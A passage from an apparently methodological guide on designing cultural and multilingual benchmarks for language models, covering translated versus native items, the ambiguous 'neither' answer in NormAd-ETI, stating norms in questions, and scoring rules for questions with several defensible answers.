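However, contributors to *Global PIQA* decided for themselves what counted as unambiguous. Native speakers checked 97.8% of the items more than once. This catches mistakes, but a few colleagues may share habits that others in their country don't, so items about norms would still need a panel. *Global PIQA* describes its items as snapshots from their authors, not necessarily representative of whole cultures.

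Benchmark builders sometimes have to drop "agnostic" items in translation too. For the translated part, the organisers wrote 109 of these items in English and dropped six from every language because they were ambiguous. One of the six depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped two more items only in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language without terms for north, south, east and west. In Urhobo, another Nigerian language, the translator kept an item by adapting loan words for "blue" and "yellow".

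Having both parts can help explain a low score, but the raw percentages are misleading because guessing gives 25% on four options and 50% on two. A simple correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

In Lingala, the best model scored 92% on the translated items and 72% on the native ones. After correction, these scores become 89% and 44%, so the gap more than doubles. In Isoko, the best scores were 60% on the translated items and 96% on the native ones, or 47% and 92% after correction. The Lingala result could mean that models know the language better than the daily life of its speakers. It could also mean that the Lingala contributors wrote harder items than the Isoko contributors did. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

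Native items also take more work than translated ones. For the translated part, native speakers corrected machine translations, changing about 13% of the characters on average. For the native part, two groups that started from model-written drafts reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of them. Jeong and colleagues generated 558 Korean items and kept 181. They removed seven near-duplicates, then 234 items that at least one model could answer from the options alone. A human reviewer rejected 136 of the remaining 317.

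### Whether a translated score already predicts the native one

If models that do well on a translated benchmark also do well on native ones, the extra labour may not be worthwhile. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues tested this by comparing translated MMLU with native tests in their five Nordic and Baltic languages. Similar rankings alone don't settle the matter, since a strong model tends to do well on everything. The researchers therefore first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on a reading test in that language:

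native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score

They then added the translated MMLU score to the formula and measured the increase in R², the share of variation between models that the formula explains. They called the evidence robust if the increase was significant, the effect was clearly positive when they resampled the models, and its direction and significance held when they left out any one of 17 model families.

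| Native test | Rank agreement (tau), culturally agnostic items | Rank agreement (tau), culturally sensitive items | Increase in R² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian quiz questions | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
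| Estonian exam questions, smaller set | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.035 | None |

A small increase can still matter. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading already explained 95.4% of the variation, so the extra 2.4 points explained about half of what remained.

In six of the seven comparisons, translated MMLU's ranking agreed slightly better with the native ranking on culturally sensitive items than on culturally agnostic ones. Some of these differences are probably noise, since only about 30 of the 668 Danish questions are agnostic. Even so, the translated score helped to predict results on the Norwegian quiz, which covers Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that overlap in content matters more than the share of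 culturally sensitive items. Translation can't add knowledge about Sweden that MMLU never contained, although the open-ended format of the Swedish facts test may matter too.

Benchmark builders can therefore often use translated items for school subjects, but they need native items to test knowledge of one country. The study's native tests mostly cover facts or skills with a settled answer, so a model could do well on all seven and still give poor advice about Danish table manners. For this reason, the findings don't extend to contested items.

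### If removal leaves the test blind to culture

A benchmark without contested items may favour models that know only the builder's culture, because it would not test their knowledge of other cultures. Removing questions can eliminate whole topics, as in the four-language bias test, which no longer covers race, religion or nationality.

This is a strong objection to dropping items without doing anything else, but it only weakly supports keeping them under their old key, because scoring against X's key can't measure what a model knows about Y.

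A better response is to remove contested items from the reasoning score and test local norms separately, with their own score. New local items can expose problems that translated ones miss. Jin and colleagues found that models were least accurate and most biased on newly written Korean templates when the text left the answer open. Models did best on those templates when the text contained the answer, so the new templates were not simply harder to understand. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation for Pakistan, reports accuracies of 0.49 to 0.68 on its new templates, lower than on its translated or modified ones. It attributes this to models' poor grasp of Pakistani sects, regions and religious minorities, but the new templates may also differ in difficulty.

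A separate local part doesn't fully answer the objection, because *Global PIQA* and *MSQA* both require a single correct answer and so can't test whether a model recognises that people within a culture disagree. Testing this requires a scoring rule that accepts several answers. Benchmark builders should also publish the items they drop, with the votes from each culture, so that users can see which topics are missing.

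### Mara's dinner, treated five ways

Suppose the item about Mara must appear in the languages of three countries, X, Y and Z. In X, 27 of 30 respondents say she should finish the food. In Y, 26 of 30 say she should leave a little. In Z, people eat from a shared dish, so most respondents say the question makes no sense.

Dropping the item everywhere takes a minute and leaves three comparable versions, none of which covers this part of hospitality.

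If the benchmark's builder drops the question only from the Z version, the Y version still has the wrong answer key. The builder has to drop it from the Y version as well, which leaves it only in the X version, where it tests knowledge of X's manners and can't help compare languages.

Changing the details works better for some countries than for others. Suppose guests in Y leave a little of what a host serves them but finish whatever they take themselves. If Mara serves herself in Y's version, "finish the food" becomes correct in both X and Y. But the two versions test different norms, one about respecting a host and one about not wasting food, so equal scores wouldn't be evidence of the same knowledge about both countries. In Z, the editor would have to replace the plate, the action and probably all four options, which amounts to writing a new item.

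If each country has its own answer key, A is correct in X and B in Y, and Z has no key because none of the options fits. The question also has to name the country. It then tests knowledge of local manners, and a model that answers correctly only for X lacks some of that knowledge for Y.

To create a native item, the builder asks people in Z to write about a situation they recognise. They might describe six people around a dish with one dumpling left and ask who should be offered it first. If 29 of 30 respondents choose the oldest person, the item has a clear answer in Z. Writers in X and Y would produce their own hospitality items, and nobody could tell whether the three are equally hard.

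The builder of a reasoning benchmark should drop Mara's item everywhere, because an item about dividing sweets can test the same deduction without depending on a norm. If the benchmark is also meant to test knowledge of local manners, the version with local answer keys belongs in a separate part for X and Y, and the dumpling item in the part for Z.

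## Stating the culture or the norm in the question

A builder who wants to keep a value-dependent item can also add its missing premise by naming a country, giving a general value that people there hold, or stating the rule itself. Each addition makes the answer easier to derive but also changes what the item tests.

### Mara's dinner at three levels of context

Suppose nearly everyone in Y agrees that a dinner guest should leave a little food. The builder can then add one of these sentences to the item about Mara, with the same four options and B ("Leave the last mouthfuls on the plate") as the key:

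- Country: "The dinner takes place in Y."
- Value and country: "The dinner takes place in Y, where guests should show that they appreciate the host's effort."
- Rule: "Guests at this home should leave a little food on the plate."

If the question names only the country, a model has to know Y's table manners and then deduce B. The item now tests knowledge of a local fact, and a wrong answer most likely means that the model doesn't know the custom.

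If the question states only the value, the model still has to know which gesture expresses appreciation in Y, because a guest can show it either by clearing her plate or by leaving some food. When the question states the rule, B follows from the text, so someone who has never heard of Y can work it out. Only this version tests deduction without also testing cultural knowledge.

### How NormAd-ETI uses the three levels

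*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) introduces NormAd-ETI, a benchmark built around these levels. Each item is a short story about etiquette, followed by a question about whether a character's action is socially acceptable, with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "neither". In one story, which closely resembles Mara's dinner, Michael empties his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The country is Egypt, the value is appreciation for the host's effort, and the rule is to leave a small amount of food. The benchmark's answer is "no", although a reader who saw only the value might well answer "yes".

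GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from norms in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews. The corrected release has 2,615 stories from 75 countries. The answer key is "yes" for 943 of them, "no" for 875 and "neither" for 797. For the "neither" stories, the team took norms from a different cultural group of countries, and the rule shown with each story is not meant to apply to that story.

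Two graduate students who saw the rule matched the answer key on 95.6% of 480 stories. Students from China, India and South Korea who saw only the value and the country matched it on 91.6% of a much smaller set, 12 stories per country. Rao and colleagues didn't report how well people do when they see only the country.

The best models of the time did worse, especially on "neither" stories, where they averaged 42% even when given the rule. Rao and colleagues suggested that the models were overconfident. A later audit found a problem with the question itself.

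### One answer for two decisions

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on five small open models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives averages over the seven models, with recall listed separately for each key.

| | Rule | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Recall of "yes" items | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
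| Recall of "no" items | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Recall of "neither" items | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |

Accuracy is lower when the question names only the country than when it states the rule. A lack of knowledge about the countries explains only part of this fall. Given just a country name, models do label many actions that break its norms as acceptable, but the "neither" items account for 54% of the fall, though they make up only 30% of the benchmark. The "no" items account for another 37%.

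One of the "neither" stories shows what goes wrong when the rule is left out. Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule shown with the story is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. It has nothing to do with greetings, so "neither" is a reasonable answer, and GPT-5.6 gives it. The country version omits the rule and states only that the story takes place in Peru. The question is now whether Maria's behaviour is acceptable in Peru, but the key is still "neither". Since nothing in the prompt points to a rule about clothes, a sensible person would say "yes", or possibly "no" if arriving early is rude there.

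The single answer depends on whether the norm applies to the action, which the audit calls applicability, and whether the action follows the norm, or conformity. "Neither" is correct when the norm does not apply. But the country-only prompt does not state the norm, so nobody can judge applicability as the answer key requires.

A model that knows a country's etiquette well can still score poorly if it never answers "neither". When given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 94% of the "yes" and "no" items correctly but none of the "neither" items, for an overall accuracy of 65%. The highest possible score without answering "neither" is 69.5%.

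*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the country-only question, in adapted form, to measure models' grasp of cultural norms. The 18 models tested beat random guessing by 44% on these questions and by 161% on questions about other people's beliefs, which Li, Xu and colleagues interpret as uneven progress. If they kept the usual proportion of "neither" items, part of the difference may come from questions where models had no way to work out the keyed answer.

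### Youden's J and the two separate tests

The audit then tested each decision separately. To test applicability, it removed the story's question about acceptability and asked models only whether the rule, or the country's norms, applied to the action. To test conformity, it used the 1,818 items where a norm applies and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers.

Accuracy would be misleading for applicability, because a model could get 69.5% by always answering that the norm applies. The audit therefore used Youden's J:

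J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of "neither" items for which the model answers that the norm does not apply, and specificity is the share of the other items for which it answers that the norm applies. A model that always answers "applies" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its J is 0. Random guessing also gives a J of 0 on average, and a perfect model has a J of 1.

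For conformity, J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 accepted 40.2% of the actions that broke a norm and rejected 3.0% of those that followed one, so its J was 1 − 0.402 − 0.030 = 0.568.

| Average J | Rule | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

When given only a country name, models still judge conformity far better than chance, but their applicability judgments are close to guessing. Even the two strongest models have applicability J scores of 0.15 and 0.11.

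This near-zero J is weak evidence about the models' ability. In the country version of Maria's case, the model must judge whether Peru's norms bear on how a guest greets her host. They surely do, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. The applicability results with the rule shown are more informative, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini both reach about 0.81 on them.

The separate test also exposed a fault in the small models. The rule applies equally to "yes" and "no" items, so a model should answer "does not apply" equally often for both. When shown the rule, the five small models gave that answer more often for "no" items, by an average of 37.8 percentage points. In effect, they often treated a broken rule as an irrelevant one. The two stronger models showed no such gap. When Gemma-4B, one of the small models, had to write a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56.0 points to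 15.2.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend reporting the two results separately, together with this gap. They studied one benchmark and did not collect new human labels, so nobody has measured how often people would also disagree with the "neither" keys.

### What defining "neither" gained and cost

NormAd-ETI doesn't specify whether "neither" means that the norm is irrelevant or that the case is ambiguous. In the audit, one added clause told models to choose this option if the rule did not apply. Recall of "neither" items rose by 33.3 percentage points when the prompt included the rule, 35.8 when it included the value and country, and 11.9 when it included only the country. But accuracy on the "yes" and "no" items fell by 13.0, 13.4 and 6.1 points, respectively.

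Because there are more than twice as many "yes" and "no" items, the losses nearly cancel the gains. With the rule in view, the change in overall accuracy is

0.305 × 33.3 − 0.695 × 13.0 ≈ +1.1 points

With only the country, overall accuracy falls by about 0.6 points. The clause mostly moved errors from one kind of item to another.

Other wordings did better. The table gives the results with the rule shown, and the last column combines the first two, weighted by their shares of the benchmark.

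| Wording | Recall of "neither" items | Accuracy on "yes" and "no" items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% | 78% |
| Only "neither" defined | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| All three options defined | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Vague clause about unclear cases | 66% | 89% | 82% |
| Four options | 94% | 55% | 67% |

Defining all three options raised recall by 26 points without hurting performance on the other items. Defining only "neither" probably drew attention to that option without making clear when to choose the others. The vague clause, which permitted the answer in unclear cases without defining it, produced more than half the recall gain of the real definition, apparently because models had tended to avoid the option without explicit permission.

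The four-option version combined relevance and acceptability, for example "not relevant, but the action seems acceptable". It identified nearly all the "neither" items but also mislabeled 44% of the other items as "neither". When the question stated only the country, that share rose to 59%.

No wording fixed the country-only version. Defining all three options in that version gave a recall of 8%, lower than the 19% from the vague clause, because the definition refers to a norm that the prompt doesn't contain.

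### Writing "none applies" and "cannot be determined" options

These results suggest several rules for an item with an option of this kind.

1. Name the reason for choosing it. "Neither" could mean that the stated rule doesn't cover the action, that the question omits a necessary fact, or that every listed action is wrong. Write "The stated rule does not cover this action", "The question does not give enough information" or "None of these actions is acceptable", and use two of them if both could be correct.
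2. Define all the options, or write each as a full sentence that needs no definition.
3. Check that the text in front of the model is enough to derive the option. "The stated rule does not cover this action" can be correct only if the item states a rule. If the builder later deletes the rule to make a harder version, they have to write a new key.
4. Offer the option on every item in the set and make it correct on some of them. If it appears only where it is correct, it gives away the answer. If it is never correct, it only penalises caution.
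5. Use two questions if the benchmark is meant to measure both whether models recognise which rule applies and whether they can apply it.
6. Report recall separately for each key, and have people answer a sample with exactly the context that the models get.

The "cannot be determined" option can give Mara's original item a correct answer. The builder could add "It depends on the custom there, which the question does not give." The text supports only this option, so a model that picks A has assumed a norm. To detect models that choose the new option whenever a question mentions manners, the builder should include a second version that states the rule, where B is correct, and require a model to get both versions right.

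### Whether a stated rule leaves anything to reason about

A common objection is that stating the norm turns the item into reading comprehension. Rao and colleagues describe the rule version of their task as entailment, or checking whether a conclusion follows from a text. The objection is correct for simple items. Given the rule, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered about 97% of the audit's "yes" and "no" items correctly, so these items are of little use for comparing strong models.

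But a reasoning benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can draw conclusions from premises. If that is too easy, the builder can make the deduction harder without hiding the norm. Mara's item could state two rules:

> In this home, guests leave a little of whatever they are served, but they must finish food served by the oldest person at the table. Mara's colleague served her rice, and his grandmother, the oldest person at the table, served her a dumpling. Some of each remains. What should Mara do?
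>
> (A) Finish both.
> (B) Leave a little of both.
> (C) Finish the dumpling and leave a little rice.
> (D) Finish the rice and leave a little of the dumpling.

The answer is C in every culture. Each wrong option also reveals a particular mistake. For example, a model that picks B has missed the exception.

*CultureForest* uses a similar structure but normally leaves the norms out of the question. It has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Each question is based on three norms, and only the correct option satisfies all three. The model is given the situation and the country and has to recall the norms. In the multiple-choice format, 14 leading models scored between 91.5% and 96.3%. When they had to judge each of the four options separately and get all four right, they scored between 25.0% and 53.3%.

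*CultureForest* interprets this drop as a sign that models are better at comparing options than at judging one alone. Part of the drop comes from requiring all four judgments to be correct. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only 52% of the time. Random guessing would score 25% when picking one of four options and about 6% when judging all four.

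A further experiment in *CultureForest* put the three norms in the prompt. Scores on the separate judgments improved, but the leading models kept roughly the same order, and the paper concludes that using the norms had become the main obstacle. This is some evidence that applying norms can still be difficult when the prompt supplies them. However, people may sometimes break some of these norms, so a model that tolerates a minor breach may be reasoning well and still be marked wrong.

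Models may also fail to follow a stated rule because it conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give. *The Culture Within* tested this with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, each with two options. In one scenario, a guest gives the host a birthday present in Indonesia, where the documented norm is to open gifts later. The table shows how often three open models chose the option that fits the country's documented norm.

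| Information given | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Country | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| True rule | 85.6% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| Country and true rule | 93.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Country and false rule | 36.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |

In the last row, the prompt stated the opposite of the true norm, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Qwen followed the false norm 56.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the true one. If a benchmark paired the two versions and gave a point only when the model followed the stated norm in both, Qwen would score between 54% and 56%. Its 98.3% is therefore partly due to norms that match the answers it would have given without them.

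Pairing the same story with opposite rules is a good way to test whether a model deduces its answer from the stated rule or answers from habit. A model that always recommends finishing the food gets one item right in each pair but never both. The builder shouldn't name a real country in these pairs, because the model may have good reason to correct a false claim about, for example, Indonesia. Wording such as "At this home" or "Assume that guests here" makes clear that the model should accept the rule.

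Small changes in how a prompt presents a norm also matter. In open-ended answers, Qwen kept to the real norm of Indonesia or another country 48% of the time when the prompt simply stated a false one. This fell to 5% when the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, and rose to 91% when the user expressed doubt about the false norm. Both questions in a pair should therefore present the rule in the same words.

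A rule that has nothing to do with the situation can be a useful distraction, because checking whether a rule is relevant is part of reasoning from it. Benchmark builders can include such rules as long as the question still has one derivable answer. In *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations*, which builds on NormAd, stating the norm raised the accuracy of 12 models by 17.8 percentage points compared with stating only the country. Adding a rule that didn't apply lowered accuracy by 24.5 points.

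### Saying whom the rule covers

A stated rule also needs a scope. "Guests leave a little food" could describe one household, everyone in Y, or all guests everywhere. ScopeBench, the set of 3,323 norms introduced earlier, tests whether models can identify how widely a norm holds. Liang and colleagues call it scope inflation when a model treats a local norm as universal, and scope deflation when it treats a universal norm as local.

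The answer options strongly affect which mistakes models make. The six models that had rarely mislabelled universal norms as local, all from the Llama and Mistral families, did so up to 22.1% of the time when the options were four countries, "universal" and "none of the above", apparently because listing countries made them more likely to choose one. With a separate yes-or-no question for each country, no model linked more than 1.85% of universal norms to a country, and the main mistake was again linking local norms to the wrong countries.

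Some of those links may not be mistakes, because neighbouring countries share customs. For example, ScopeBench lists the chopsticks rule as Chinese, but people in Japan follow it too.

Liang and colleagues also gave 21 models statements that misdescribed a norm's scope. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and judged the replies. One model mostly refused the task. The other 20 accepted the error or added a new one in 29% to 51% of cases, and did worst when a statement presented a universal norm as a local custom. Accuracy at labelling norms barely correlated with these results (0.09), so a model's multiple-choice score for scope is a poor guide to what it will tell a user.

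The question about Mara's dinner only needs to specify "at this home." For a question about torture, the builder should leave out the country unless it affects the facts, because naming it suggests that the answer might differ elsewhere.

### What a country name brings with it

Naming a country clearly helps. In *The Culture Within*, models given no cultural information gave advice that fitted five English-speaking countries better than the rest, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

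Naming a country can also invite a stereotype. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 survey questions as if they were people from 30 European Social Survey countries. When the models knew only each person's gender, age and birth year, their average answers by country were unrelated to the real averages (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but further details such as education, income and politics did not consistently improve it. The models were still almost useless for predicting individuals' answers. Wang concludes that the name triggers one assumption about the whole country, and that details about the person do not change it. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results was closer to the real averages than any of the models' answers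 were.

Larger models may handle individual details better, but the four leading models that Eriksson and colleagues tested understated the differences between societies. Naming a country can therefore lead a model to a stereotyped answer on one question and barely change its answer on another. The four models' errors were also smaller for more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers controlled for how typical each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

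The answer key can contain a stereotype too. NormAd-ETI, *CultureForest* and *The Culture Within* all take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, which, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, captures only the dominant account of each country. Because the three benchmarks share this source, agreement between them is weak evidence that a norm is real, and none of them can show whether people within a country disagree.

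A builder who wants to test knowledge of country Y should write the item to ask what most people there expect, and confirm the answer key with a panel from Y. If Mara belongs to a minority with other customs, the item should say so. A test of deduction doesn't need a country, because Mara's host can tell her before dinner that in their family, guests always leave a little food on the plate.

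## Scoring questions with several defensible answers

A builder who keeps contested questions has to decide how many points each answer gets, and the scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose the benchmark keeps the question about Mara's dinner, the question names the country, and large panels in X and Y have each picked the best option.

| | A: finish the food | B: leave a little | C: ask for a bag | D: put it back |
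|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Y | 25% | 65% | 5% | 5% |

In the formulas below, p(o) is the share of people who choose option o, and q(o) is how often the model chooses it. A model that always answers A has q(A) = 1.

### One key for everyone, or one for each culture

The usual rule is a single majority key:

score = 1 if the model picks the option with the most votes overall, otherwise 0

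Pooling X and Y equally gives A 47.5% of the votes and B 42.5%, so A becomes the key, although only a quarter of people in Y chose it. The key also depends on how many respondents come from each group. If a share w comes from X, A gets 0.25 + 0.45w of the votes and B gets 0.65 − 0.45w, so A wins only if w is above 44.4%. With 40 people from X and 60 from Y, the key would be B, even with the same vote shares within each group. A model can do well under this rule by answering like whichever group supplied the most respondents.

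With a key for each culture, the same formula uses only the votes from the country named in the question. A is now correct in X and B in Y, and a model that always answers A gets half the points. The score shows whether the model picks the most common answer in each country, but it doesn't reflect the 30% of people in X and 35% in Y who chose something else, because a split of 51 to 49 produces the same key as a split of 99 to 1. A model can therefore get full marks by learning one stereotype per country.

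### Accepting a set of options

A more lenient rule accepts every option with enough support:

score = 1 if p(o) ≥ t for the option the model picks, otherwise 0

If the threshold t is 20%, A and B are both correct in both countries. A model that cannot distinguish X from Y then gets full marks as long as it avoids C and D. If t is 25%, only A is correct in X, but both are still correct in Y. Small panels make the set of correct answers even less stable. Option B has exactly 20% support in X, so a panel of 30 puts it at or above the 20% threshold only 57% of the time.

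Accepting more options also raises the score from random guessing. If two of four options are accepted, guessing scores 50% on average, so the benchmark's builder has to correct each item for chance before combining items with different numbers of accepted answers.

A bigger problem is that forced-choice votes can't show who would also have accepted another option, so the builder needs the yes-or-no votes described earlier. Suppose they come out like this:

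| Would accept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

People in X mostly prefer finishing the food (option A) but also find leaving a little acceptable, while people in Y disagree about whether an empty plate is acceptable. A reasonable rule is to count an option as correct if at least 80% of people accept it, count it as wrong if at most 20% do, and otherwise leave it unscored. The question then has two correct answers in X and one in Y, where choosing A does not affect a model's score.

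### True or false on every option

Acceptance votes also provide a key for a stricter format, in which the model judges each option separately. There are two obvious ways to score it:

partial score = correct judgments ÷ all judgments

strict score = 1 if every judgment is correct, otherwise 0

In X, the key is true, true, false, false. A model that accepts only A gets 0.75 under the partial rule and 0 under the strict one. The partial rule is easy to game, since a model that rejects everything gets 0.75 on any four-option item with one correct answer. The strict rule prevents this and lowers the score for random guessing to 1 in 16, but it treats a model with one mistake like a model with four. A compromise is

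overlap = options that both the model and the key accept ÷ options that either accepts

which gives 0.5 to the model that accepts only A, 0.5 to one that accepts everything, and 0 to one that rejects everything.

CulturalBench, a set of questions about everyday culture in 45 regions, shows how much the format affects scores. Five people answered each question and could select several options, and a question was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. Some questions therefore have more than one correct answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. In the true-or-false format, where a model must judge all four options correctly to score, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on questions with several. If the four judgments were independent, those scores would correspond to getting 84% and 68% of single judgments right. The benchmark's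 creators attribute the drop to models tending to settle on one answer.

Those averages are for models from 2024 and 2025. *CAReDiO* (2025), which introduces a way of generating cultural training data, reports somewhat newer results. GPT-5 scored 88.8% on CulturalBench in the multiple-choice format and 59.5% in the true-or-false format. GPT-4.1 scored 89.8% and 59.5%, and its true-or-false score rose to 63.5% when the prompt gave it the role of someone from the culture. Human performance on the benchmark is about 92%. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasons before answering and 84.6% when it doesn't. Scores this high suggest that *x1* used the multiple-choice format. None of these results are reported separately for questions with one correct answer and questions with several, so they don't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

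On *CultureForest*, the format also changes which model leads. DeepSeek-V3 beats GPT-5.2 on multiple choice (94.0% to 92.4%) but loses when both have to judge every option (25.0% to 53.3%). The small model Phi-3.5-mini fell from 80.4% to 0.5%, well below the 6% expected from coin flips, so it probably has a fixed habit, such as accepting nearly every option.

Models have the same trouble with questions that aren't about culture. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested models on "select all that apply" questions, and the best one chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time. The main difficulty was working out how many answers were correct. A model may therefore get a low strict score on a cultural item partly because it misjudged the number of correct answers, and not only because it doesn't know the manners involved. Reporting the overlap score beside the strict one helps to distinguish these causes.

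### Putting the combination into the options

Another approach keeps one correct option but lets that option describe several answers. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) rebuilt 4,999 questions from CommonsenseQA this way. Each option joins two statements with AND (both are plausible), OR (at least one is) or NEITHER/NOR (neither is). For Mara's dinner in X, the correct option could be "Finishing the food and leaving a little are both acceptable", so the question could be scored with ordinary accuracy.

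GPT-4o-mini wrote the statements and selected three plausible and four implausible ones per question. A program combined them into 19,996 items, a quarter of which mix the three operators (AND, OR and NEITHER/NOR). For 250 questions, two people judged whether each statement was correct and whether most others would agree. By their judgments, 96.4% of the OR items and 89.2% of the AND items had the right answer marked, but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR items did.

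Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 82.5 (out of 100) on AND items, 70.1 on OR items and 39.6 on NEITHER/NOR items. An older model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 13.9% of the NEITHER/NOR items correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have picked the plausible statements and ignored the negation. In a very small test, people got seven of ten such items right. Junias and Pacheco conclude that models have trouble combining judgments of plausibility, especially when the question involves negation.

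If people confirm only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR answer keys, a model with perfect judgment would lose about a quarter of the points. Yet Flan-T5, a small model trained on the benchmark's own training items, scored 89.2 on the NEITHER/NOR questions. Unless the researchers corrected the test keys first, Flan-T5 must have learned something about how GPT-4o-mini writes implausible statements. Trained models could learn similar patterns on any cultural benchmark whose options come from one generator.

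For value-dependent items, combined options such as "both are acceptable" suit places like X, where people clearly accept both actions. In Y, that option would be correct for at most 60% of people, so it is a poor fit. It is probably better to write "Both of these would be rude" than to use NEITHER/NOR, so that the item tests manners more than logic.

### Credit in proportion to the votes

Instead of drawing a line between right and wrong, the builder can give each option credit equal to its share of the vote:

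credit for option o = p(o)

average credit = sum over the options of p(o) × q(o)

In X, A now earns 0.70, B earns 0.20, and C and D earn 0.05 each. This looks like a way to respect disagreement, but it still favours the majority answer. A model that always picks A averages 0.70. A model that reproduces the people's answers exactly, choosing A 70% of the time, B 20% and so on, averages

0.70² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.535

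Every time the model picks an answer other than A, it scores less than the 0.70 it would get for A. Two random people from X give the same answer with probability 0.535, so a model that always gives the majority answer scores higher than a person from X would on average.

Two adjustments help. The highest possible credit is 0.70 in X, 0.65 in Y and 0.50 on an evenly split item, so contested items pull down everyone's score unless the builder divides by the largest share. To reward the whole pattern of answers, the builder can subtract a penalty for certainty:

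adjusted credit = 2 × (sum of p(o) × q(o)) − (sum of q(o)²)

Always answering A in X now scores 1.40 − 1 = 0.40, while reproducing the people's answers scores the maximum, 1.07 − 0.535 = 0.535. Statisticians use the same quadratic rule to score weather forecasts because it gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

### What psychologists learned from consensus scoring

Psychologists have long scored questions that have no objectively correct answer. A situational judgment test describes a difficult situation, often at work, and asks people to choose the best response or rate several. The scoring key comes from experts or from the consensus of a large group. The related Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test can score each answer by the proportion of a reference sample that gave it, which is the share rule above.

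When people rate each response, a common score is the distance from the group's average ratings:

error = sum over the responses of (person's rating − group's mean rating)²

Scoring test-takers by the squared differences between their ratings and a group's mean ratings has a well-known weakness. Suppose the group's means for four responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, are 3.6, 3.2, 2.5 and 2.4. Someone who rates them 5, 4, 2 and 1 has the order right but a total error of 4.81, while someone who rates every response 3 has an error of only 1.01. Test-takers can therefore improve their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, and groups that tend to use the ends do worse for reasons unrelated to judgment. Correlating each person's ratings with the group's means fixes most of this, since the person with the right order gets a correlation of 0.99 and the person who answered 3 throughout gets no credit.

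*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for all countries, near the middle of almost every scale. Such answers can be fairly close to every country's average without reflecting any country in particular. The study therefore scored models by combining the distance of their answers from the real values with their distance from the global average.

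The comparison with psychology is limited because employers can test a consensus key against outside evidence, by checking whether people who score well on a situational judgment test later do better at work. There is no equivalent check for an answer about whether Mara should finish her food.

### Comparing whole distributions

The remaining approach ignores which answer is correct and measures how far the model's answers are from the people's. The simplest such measure is total variation distance:

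TV = ½ × (sum over the options of |p(o) − q(o)|)

A distance of 0 means identical distributions, and 1 means no overlap. In X, always answering A gives ½ × (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.30. Reproducing the people's answers gives 0, so it now ranks first. Under share credit, always answering A scored higher, 0.70 to 0.535.

The table compares five ways of answering, averaged over X and Y. The accepted set uses the 20% threshold. Higher is better in every column except the last.

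| How the model answers | Pooled key | Key per culture | Accepted set | Share credit | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| A in X, B in Y | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| The same mixture in both (47.5% A, 42.5% B) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Each country's own distribution | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

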